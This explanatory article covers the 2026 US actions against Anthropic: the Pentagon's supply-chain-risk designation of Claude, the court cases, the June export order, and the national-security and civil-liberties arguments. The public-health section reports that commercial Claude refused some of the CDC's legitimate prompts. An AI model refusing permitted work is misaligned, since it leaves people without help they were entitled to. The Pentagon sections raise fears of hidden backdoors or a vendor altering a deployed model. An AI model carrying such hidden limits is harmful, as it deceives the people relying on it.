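# Reactions to government bans on AI developers: the security case, the civil-liberties case, safety advocates, industry and the public

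## What a government ban on an AI developer is, and what happened in 2026

A government ban on an AI developer is a state order that fully or partly stops the company from selling, exporting or offering a product. Few of these orders cover a company's whole business. A firm can lose its military contracts but still sell to banks and hospitals, or lose its foreign customers but keep its domestic ones. In 2026 the United States issued two bans against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In February and March the government shut Anthropic out of federal work, and in June it put two of the company's models under an export order. Both bans started an argument about how much control a state should have over the makers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

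### Four kinds of ban

Exclusion from government contracts stops the state from buying a product, and often stops its contractors from using it in government work. Private customers with no government business can keep using it. The main example here is the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its systems in 2026.

Under export licensing, a developer needs a government licence before it can provide its technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department imposed this requirement on two Claude models in June 2026.

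A regulator's block on a service affects the general public. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks.

A ban on official devices is the mildest of the four. In February 2025, Australia told its federal agencies to remove the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government equipment, but Australians could still use it on their own phones.

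News reports call all of these "bans", which causes confusion because a reason for one is often not a reason for another. Concern about where a chatbot sends its users' data may justify keeping it off a civil servant's laptop, but it has little bearing on whether an American company should need a licence to serve a customer in Canada.

### What the legal tools do, and for whom Congress built them

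The Pentagon dispute began with usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a developer's model. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic's restrictions work. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. The safeguards are much weaker in Claude Gov, the version for national-security users. Its monitoring cannot intervene, and it records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for Pentagon work and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model.

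That policy was already looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which would remove the developer's list and let the customer use the model for anything the law allows.

A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which lets an agency exclude the supplier from contracts. An agency that merely dislikes a vendor's terms has simpler options, such as buying from someone else. If the vendor has misbehaved, the agency can suspend or debar it under procedures that give the company notice and a chance to answer. Designation is meant for the risk that somebody will tamper with the product. It also affects other companies, because the label stops Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic's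 models on defence contracts, as the trade publication MeriTalk explained.

The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, and they define the danger differently. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers the danger of "an adversary" sabotaging a national-security system, maliciously adding an unwanted function to it or subverting it in some other way. Such systems include those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The Pentagon named the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" in its 2012 instructions for applying the predecessor provision.

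Before using section 3252, the Secretary of Defense must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The company gets no hearing beforehand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed that Congress left out a hearing because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors, who lack due-process rights.

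The newer statute is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed it the year after the US government ordered the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky off federal networks. Its definition uses "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary", it covers information technology much more broadly, and civilian agencies can use it as well as the Pentagon. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls it "rarely used". Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under section 3252 start in a trial court, so the dispute produced two lawsuits. Under either statute, the label usually goes to a company that officials suspect of ties to an adversarial government, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation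 as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

Export controls fall under a different department and a different body of law. The Commerce Department licenses exports of goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses, usually with a foreign buyer in mind, such as a Chinese chip factory. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, without writing a general rule. In 2022 it used one to tell the chipmaker Nvidia to stop sending its best AI chips to China without permission. Officials designed this system around shipments and blueprints, and it is hard to apply to a model that people use over the internet, because the company running the service seldom knows a user's nationality.

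### The Pentagon dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company to bring AI into its operations. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. These facts, and most of the later ones up to early March, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated them as undisputed.

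In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy by ordering that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

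Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it. By that account, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, none of whom would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He also raised the opposite possibility, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

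At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. The Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

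Civilian agencies complied within days, some within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that same Friday, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that followed over the next week.

The paperwork came afterwards, starting on 2 March with a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the case against Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and the company received notice the next day. He acted under both statutes. The letter before the California court cites section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit judges describe a determination, also made on 3 March, under section 4713. Their order is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to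 Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post, and did not forbid a company that sells boots to the military, for example, from buying Claude. Government lawyers later said the section 3252 letter excluded Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from procurements that involve national-security systems.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors' current and future contracts. The California court dates this order to 5 March. The D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

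Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. The California judge blocked the measures before her on 26 March and held them unlawful on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

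The litigation did not keep Claude in the Pentagon. Even the California injunction had left the department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. As of 11 September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's products. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), relaying the BBC's story in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, wrote that the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was embedded in so many systems. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence. The Pentagon had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

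### The export order of June 2026

According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic announced on 12 June 2026 that it had received an export-control directive covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company shut off both models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

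### Who responded

Most of the arguments come from four groups. National-security advocates emphasize the state's need to control the tools its forces depend on, while civil-liberties groups emphasize free speech and fair procedure. AI safety advocates and researchers ask what the models might do and whether a ban reduces that danger. Industry and allied policy groups care about investment and whether companies can know the rules in advance. The wider public's views are known mostly from opinion surveys.

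Amicus briefs, the written arguments that outsiders file in a court case, show that the groups overlap and that members of the same group can take opposite sides. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists former service secretaries and former senior national-security officials in support of Anthropic, and Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute in support of the government. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, signed the same brief as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete directly with Anthropic, also filed on its side in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned the judge that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI, a concern about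 both speech and safety.

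## The case for state control: national-security advocates

The Pentagon's case is stronger than its limited outside support in court suggests, and much of it would apply to any AI developer. Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum, share that case with the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank set up by veterans of Trump's first administration. AFPI filed the only amicus brief backing the government, on 23 April. None of the amicus filers that Anthropic (2026) listed in its D.C. Circuit brief a day earlier supported the government.

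National-security advocates argue that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters, and that a supplier has a veto over those decisions if it can withhold, alter or place conditions on a tool the military depends on. They add that language models are hard to inspect, so buyers have to trust the maker. Once that trust is gone, they argue, it is prudent to shut the supplier out, even without proof that it means harm.

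### Who decides about war

Hegseth's January order on AI contracts was part of a wider strategy set out in a Department of War (2026) memorandum. In it, he called military AI a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The word "lawful" is important to the argument because Congress writes the law on surveillance and weapons, courts interpret it, and voters can replace the politicians responsible but not the management of a software company. On this view, if the law on domestic surveillance is out of date, as Anthropic says, Congress should fix it rather than leave a supplier to make up for it through terms of service.

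Trump and Hegseth made the same point more crudely in posts on 27 February, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced. Trump wrote that the decision on how to fight wars "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), argued that a company cannot build a world-changing technology, sell it to the military, market itself as indispensable and then decide when the country may use it in its own defence. Operational control, in O'Neill's phrase, cannot rest with a "private permission structure". This argument turns the developers' own claims against them, because the more a company insists that its models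 will shape the balance of power between states, the stranger it seems for that company alone to set the terms of their use.

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", as Amodei wrote on 26 February. He also wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. But Anthropic regards a usage restriction as a statement of what its product can safely do, while the Pentagon regards it as an instruction to soldiers from somebody outside the chain of command.

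Anyone who argues that elected officials should control military AI also has to accept accountability to Congress, where the Pentagon's position is weaker. In his letters notifying congressional committees of the designation, Hegseth did not describe any less intrusive measure that he had considered. At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and Navy combat veteran, demanded that Michael explain how the Pentagon could call Anthropic a security risk while American troops were using Claude in combat against Iran, according to Kelly's office.

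### The vendor's veto

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude strengthened the veto argument. Until shortly before the designation, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The same contract terms give a company far more leverage when it is the only supplier than when it has several competitors.

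Michael's favourite example is a hypersonic missile attack on the United States. In early December 2025 he asked Amodei what would happen if Anthropic's models could help stop one. The answer outraged him, as *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported. Michael later told Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that in this scenario the military has 90 seconds to act and no human can do the job. He said Anthropic's side allowed that such a case might qualify for an exemption, but told him to phone each time he needed one. Anthropic has called that account "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it.

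Part of the Pentagon's formal case rests on this exchange. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a court declaration of 24 March, he traced the phrase to a meeting on 4 December, apparently the one where this exchange took place. There, he said, Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to cross a red line. The record contains no other evidence that the company sought a say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was offering to relax a restriction. But he has a point that such an offer would be worth little, because a commander with only 90 seconds cannot spend them trying to phone an executive.

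On a podcast, Michael connected the scenario to Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. He added that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, SecurityWeek reported. This implies that the armed forces have their own way of deciding when a machine may act alone and do not need a vendor's.

It is less clear how Anthropic could exercise a veto. In a 17 March filing, the government warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). This appears to be impossible once the Pentagon has deployed a model. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot then access, alter or shut down the model.

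Anthropic could still apply slower kinds of pressure. It could decline to supply its next model, or end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms. This would matter to the Pentagon because Hegseth demanded in a January memorandum that it have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. But other suppliers can do the same. Shortly after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon and said it had secured every safety term Anthropic wanted, plus extra guardrails. It also acknowledged in a published Q&A that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, drew attention to that acknowledgement. The Pentagon therefore accepted a veto from OpenAI, if a right to leave after a breach counts as one.

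### A product the buyer cannot take apart

Michael also wrote in his memorandum that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors.

"Black box" is a fair description of the technology. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training. Engineers do not write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from the numbers what it will do in an untested situation. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, explained what this means for a buyer at a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. An army can take a rifle apart to check that the maker built it to specification, but it cannot check Claude that way. The Pentagon also needs new models regularly, and each one gives the maker another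 chance to train in a limit without disclosing it. Judge Lin asked whether drones posed the same problem, since any new shipment might contain altered software. Harlow answered that AI models are so large and opaque that they differ even from ordinary software.

Michael had made a similar argument on CNBC, in remarks that Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quoted critically. He objected to a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model", referring to Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it trains the model to follow. His concern therefore extends beyond secret code to the possibility that a model might hesitate over a lawful military task because its developer trained it to follow values that the Pentagon does not share.

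The government's best concrete example comes from public health. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, which has different safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of hidden limits in military models. But it shows that a safeguard meant for the public can block legitimate government work, and that users may find out only when they need an answer.

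Two facts weaken the argument as a reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so opacity alone would count equally against Google, xAI and OpenAI. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. They partly substitute for inspecting the model's internal workings. Testing cannot cover every situation, but the government's record contains no discussion of why it would miss the biases or drift that Michael feared.

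The government also shifted the emphasis of its case. In March it focused on what Anthropic might do to Claude during an operation. By July, with the evidence on access unrebutted, it focused on what the company might train into the next version. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called the shift a sign of pretext. But the July argument is better, because every developer controls its model before delivery.

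### Exclusion without proof of bad intent

If all frontier models are opaque, the case against this particular supplier depends on trust. Michael said the risk grew during the negotiations. In his account, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then claimed an approval role, and became hostile in the press while private talks continued. Finally, during active military operations, its leadership questioned how the armed forces were using its technology.

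That last episode sounds the most alarming, but the public knows very little about it. An Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, asked a question of a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Harlow told the judge that the details were unsuitable for the public record and that the contractor had found the question itself worrying. Before the ban, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question. Michael later cited a leaked staff memo in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". The press report on that memo is dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth made his determination, so it cannot have been one of his reasons.

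None of this proves that anyone planned sabotage, but AFPI says the Pentagon does not need such proof. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, AFPI senior fellow Thayer (2026) wrote that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition critical technology "can create an operational risk even without an intent to sabotage". Thayer granted that courts may review national-security claims and that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business. He objects to a firm taking the benefits of a place inside military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

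Similarly, an agency that doubts an employee's reliability can withdraw their security clearance without waiting for a leak. The Pentagon also risks more harm by wrongly trusting a supplier, which could lead to deaths, than by wrongly excluding one, which would lose money. The D.C. Circuit weighed the interests in much the same way when it declined to suspend the designation in April.

However, the government's behaviour is hard to reconcile with real distrust. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. News reports that month indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Because Mythos was a later version, its use is harder to explain than the troops' continued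 use of the older Claude for six months. A defender of the designation can say that the older Claude was a fixed model the Pentagon had already tested, and that the danger lay in later versions.

### Former officials who disagree

Many people who spent their careers in the security establishment sided with Anthropic. Clearinghouse's docket shows that former service secretaries and retired senior officers submitted a brief on 12 March, and former senior national-security officials filed another four days later. Leon Panetta, who led the CIA and then the Pentagon under President Obama, filed jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on 22 April.

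A bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials also wrote to Congress asking for an investigation. They called the designation "a category error", according to Rocco in *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk*. One of them, Morgan Plummer of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said separately that Congress designed these powers to keep foreign adversaries out of American supply chains. Anthropic's restrictions, by contrast, were in writing. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to them, and the Pentagon's own security agency had cleared the company while they were in force.

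Mongan made a stronger version of the objection at the July hearing. He argued that a real saboteur would never take a public stand over contract terms, but would promise whatever the Pentagon asked and do the damage quietly. The government answered that a company's public statements can be evidence of its intentions. That is true to a point, and a supplier with strong convictions may well act on them later. But it leaves an honest supplier in a bad position, because stating one limit openly becomes a reason to suspect it of hiding others.

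Plummer also warned that using the power on a domestic firm could chill innovation and weaken the technology industry the military relies on. A company considering defence work now has to allow for the chance that a dispute over terms will make it lose business with other contractors as well as the Pentagon. So far this does not appear to have deterred the largest developers, since Google, xAI and OpenAI all expanded their Pentagon work after the ban. Smaller firms may be staying away, but it is hard to count the contracts they decided not to seek.

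The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, took a middle position in its brief supporting Anthropic. It wrote that the power to deal with supply-chain risks "deserves serious respect", but that section 4713 defines the risk in technical terms and the wider Act favours mitigation over outright bans (Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in "Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War"*). On that reading, if the Pentagon suspects hidden guardrails, it should first test for them.

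### What a designation adds to changing vendor

Nobody in the dispute denies that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Eastman (2026) sided with Hegseth in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, written for the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection. Eastman took Hegseth's central point to be that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic would agree with that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude. The Justice Department told the California court that Anthropic's terms of service "have become unacceptable to the Executive Branch" (*Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban*, Bloomberg Government, 2026), which is a good reason to buy from another supplier.

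If Hegseth had only ended the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic and signed with a rival, Claude could still have reached military systems through other companies' products, as it did through Palantir's Maven. The designation closes that route too. On a podcast that Semafor quoted, Michael explained why he wanted this: "I don't want Lockheed Martin using their model to design weapons for me." He did not object to Boeing using Claude to build commercial jets.

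Control over contractors is a real addition, and it addresses a legitimate concern if one accepts Michael's view of the model. But it is doubtful that section 3252 covers his own example. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the exclusion covers information technology bought for inclusion in a national-security system, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. When an engineer uses Claude to draft part of a missile, Claude does not become part of the missile. Section 4713 covers information technology more broadly and is probably a better fit.

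The Pentagon might have achieved much the same result by negotiating limits on Claude's use with each contractor that mattered. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the department chose designation over a less intrusive measure because it had to act quickly. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that an agency that distrusts a model can simply decline to do business with its maker (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The need for speed plausibly explains keeping Anthropic out of new contracts, which the designation did immediately, but it is a poor explanation for including systems already running Claude, since the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove it from them.

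A designation is also a public warning about the company. Dunbar argued that the label damages Anthropic's reputation and could lead to exclusions across the government. Those effects would be the purpose of the label if a firm had been caught planting malicious code, because every other buyer would need to know. But the Pentagon's main complaint was about contract terms for weapons and surveillance, which doesn't help a hospital or a bank decide whether to buy Claude.

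## The case against: civil-liberties groups

Civil-liberties groups mostly accept that the Pentagon may buy its AI from someone else, but they object to the government's other actions towards Anthropic. In their view, officials punished the company for criticising them, demanded a contract term that leaves Americans open to surveillance, and imposed a severe penalty without first hearing the company's side. Different groups made these arguments, and not all of the groups think well of Anthropic.

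### Punishment for criticism

The free-speech case comes mainly from a coalition of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan free-speech group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The coalition filed in the California case on 9 March and 17 June. The June filing, FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), supports Anthropic's claim that the government retaliated against it for speech the First Amendment protects. Such a claim depends on motive, because an official can lawfully act against a supplier for many reasons, but not because of its protected speech.

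Motive is usually hard to prove, but the coalition told the judge that she "need not guess" at it here because officials had announced it. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "ideological whims" and promised a move to a "more patriotic" service. In his formal memorandum, Emil Michael counted it against the company that it had chosen to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The memorandum is the better evidence because it is the official justification for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which makes the company's complaints to the press part of the government's case against it.

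The coalition also argued that other companies would learn to keep quiet and to keep their distance from Anthropic. It compared the case with the government's treatment of Harvard University and of the makers of an app that reports sightings of immigration officers.

One objection is that a government buyer need not fund a critic. In a court filing on 17 March, the government said Anthropic wanted "to force the government to continue to use its products and services", according to Gold's *Former judges side with Anthropic*. In a brief filed the same day, 149 former judges wrote that nobody was trying to do so, and that Anthropic asked only that it "not be punished on its way out the door".

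FIRE et al. take a harder line in a footnote. They grant that the Pentagon generally has leeway to choose its suppliers, but call even ending the contract "highly suspect" if criticism was the reason. They rely on a 1996 Supreme Court case about a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised the county commissioners. Under that precedent, the government may not withhold a benefit because of someone's protected speech, even if they had no right to the benefit.

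The footnote is harder to defend than the rest of the brief. Anthropic's refusal of a clause the Pentagon wanted is enough to explain why the Pentagon would end the contract, whatever Amodei had written in public. But the refusal does not explain why Hegseth told military suppliers to stop all commercial activity with the company, or why the Treasury had to drop Claude. The retaliation claim is therefore much stronger against the blacklisting than against the loss of the contract.

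### Whether a model's limits are speech

The coalition had a practical reason to argue for more than a right to criticise. If only Anthropic's public statements count as speech, the government can say it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term, which is ordinary business conduct. But if Claude's design and the usage restrictions are also speech, punishing the refusal violates the First Amendment too.

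Courts accepted in the 1990s that computer code can express ideas, but not every feature of a program does, so FIRE et al. rely on newer rulings about editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social-media company's decisions about what to show its users as expression, much like a newspaper's. The coalition argues that Anthropic makes the same kind of choices when its staff select training data, write down the principles they want Claude to follow, and train the model to judge its own answers against them. Nobody at Anthropic writes the individual answers or refusals, but each one implements those decisions. The coalition sees the usage policy as reinforcing the same values. On this view, a demand to remove the safeguards is compelled speech, like ordering a newspaper to print an article it had rejected.

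The comparison is most convincing for a public chatbot that declines to write propaganda, and less so when the model also takes actions. One of the coalition's examples is a Claude that reads intelligence reports, picks targets, selects weapons and launches strikes with no human involved. The coalition says that forcing Anthropic to allow this would make Claude "express ideas that Anthropic does not wish to express". A list of targets might count as expression, but it is hard to describe a missile launch that way. A judge could accept that Claude's trained values are expressive and still treat the launch as conduct.

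Usage restrictions are a harder case still, because for Pentagon work they exist only in the contract. Deleting the two disputed clauses would not by itself have changed Claude Gov's output. In its March summary of the case, EFF (2026) objected to the government making a company "rewrite its code", but the California court described a demand for new contract language.

The coalition can point to signs that the Pentagon wanted more than the "all lawful uses" clause. Hegseth's complaint about patriotism and Michael's about preferences "baked into the model" both concern what Claude has learned to value. The clause did not order the model to be retrained on values the government preferred, which would look much more like compelled speech.

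A broad reading of the theory would also cause problems outside this dispute. FIRE et al. quote the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote that requiring companies to train models on a specific set of constitutional principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". A law that required models to refuse help with biological weapons might face the same objection. Libertarians may welcome that result, but anyone who wants binding safety rules for AI has reason to hesitate before adopting the argument.

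Anthropic won in California without needing the argument that limits on a technology's use are protected speech in their own right. The judge ruled for the company on retaliation and left that question open, as coalition member EFF acknowledged in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026).

### What "all lawful uses" would allow

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, think the word "lawful", which national-security advocates rely on heavily, offers very little protection. They explain why in a 16 March brief to the D.C. Circuit, attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The brief covers only surveillance, not autonomous weapons.

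The civil-liberties case begins with data that the government buys. Phones and apps record where people go and what they read, and commercial brokers collect and sell those records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. The company X-Mode paid app developers to include its tracking code, then sold the data to military customers. Its sources included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies has warned that such data "can be misused to pry into private lives".

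Until recently, the labour involved limited what anyone could do with these records. A file of phone movements may contain no names, so an analyst has to work out whose phone is whose, perhaps from where each one is overnight. ACLU and CDT argue that AI removes this limit, because it can match devices to people and combine location trails with browsing records and social-media posts across a whole population. EFF gives the example of an agency that infers someone's ties to a mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, the accounts they follow and their location during services. Other parts of the government already do related work. Customs and Border Protection, for example, uses a program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop.

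The two groups say the law has not kept up. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena when it demands certain data from a communications provider, but the act does not cover purchases from a broker. The Pentagon maintains that the main statute on foreign-intelligence surveillance does not cover them either. Its manual lets staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a Pentagon function requires it, and it counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone-location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that decision narrow and says it does not address purchases.

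The ACLU and CDT also distrust how officials interpret the laws that do apply. The National Security Agency once had authority to obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. For nearly a decade it used that authority to collect records of virtually every American phone call, on the theory that some might be useful. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People who suspect they are under government surveillance struggle to sue, because they cannot prove it and the government can invoke state secrets. In practice, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" therefore allows whatever the executive's own lawyers consider lawful.

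Michael answered that the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so the contract did not need to. An article on the legal site Just Security replied that this depends on what counts as surveillance, since the assurance seems to leave out data that the government buys. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, by Bang and Gallagher for Bloomberg, reported that the trade in such data is "lightly regulated", which supports the two groups on that point.

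The ACLU and CDT make a good case that the law would leave room for mass surveillance, but they do not show that anyone at the Pentagon intended to use Claude for it. They concede that the public knows relatively little about how the government now uses AI. The Pentagon's refusal to accept the restriction does not prove intent either, because the Pentagon objected on principle to any supplier's list of forbidden uses. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thought such a plan "seems unlikely" given the restrictions in US law. It also quotes Guariglia, a surveillance researcher, who answers that governments tend to build the capability first and find uses for it later.

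### A weak and revocable protection

A developer's refusal might protect the public where the law leaves these gaps, but terms of service are a poor substitute for a statute. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or a news report. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and its future managers could give up the rest.

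Anthropic's restriction on surveillance was also narrower than it sounds. The ACLU and CDT point to reporting that the company did not object to Claude being used on material collected under the foreign-intelligence statute. That material can include Americans' messages to people abroad, which the government obtains without a warrant. The groups say this raises "important questions" about where the company drew its line.

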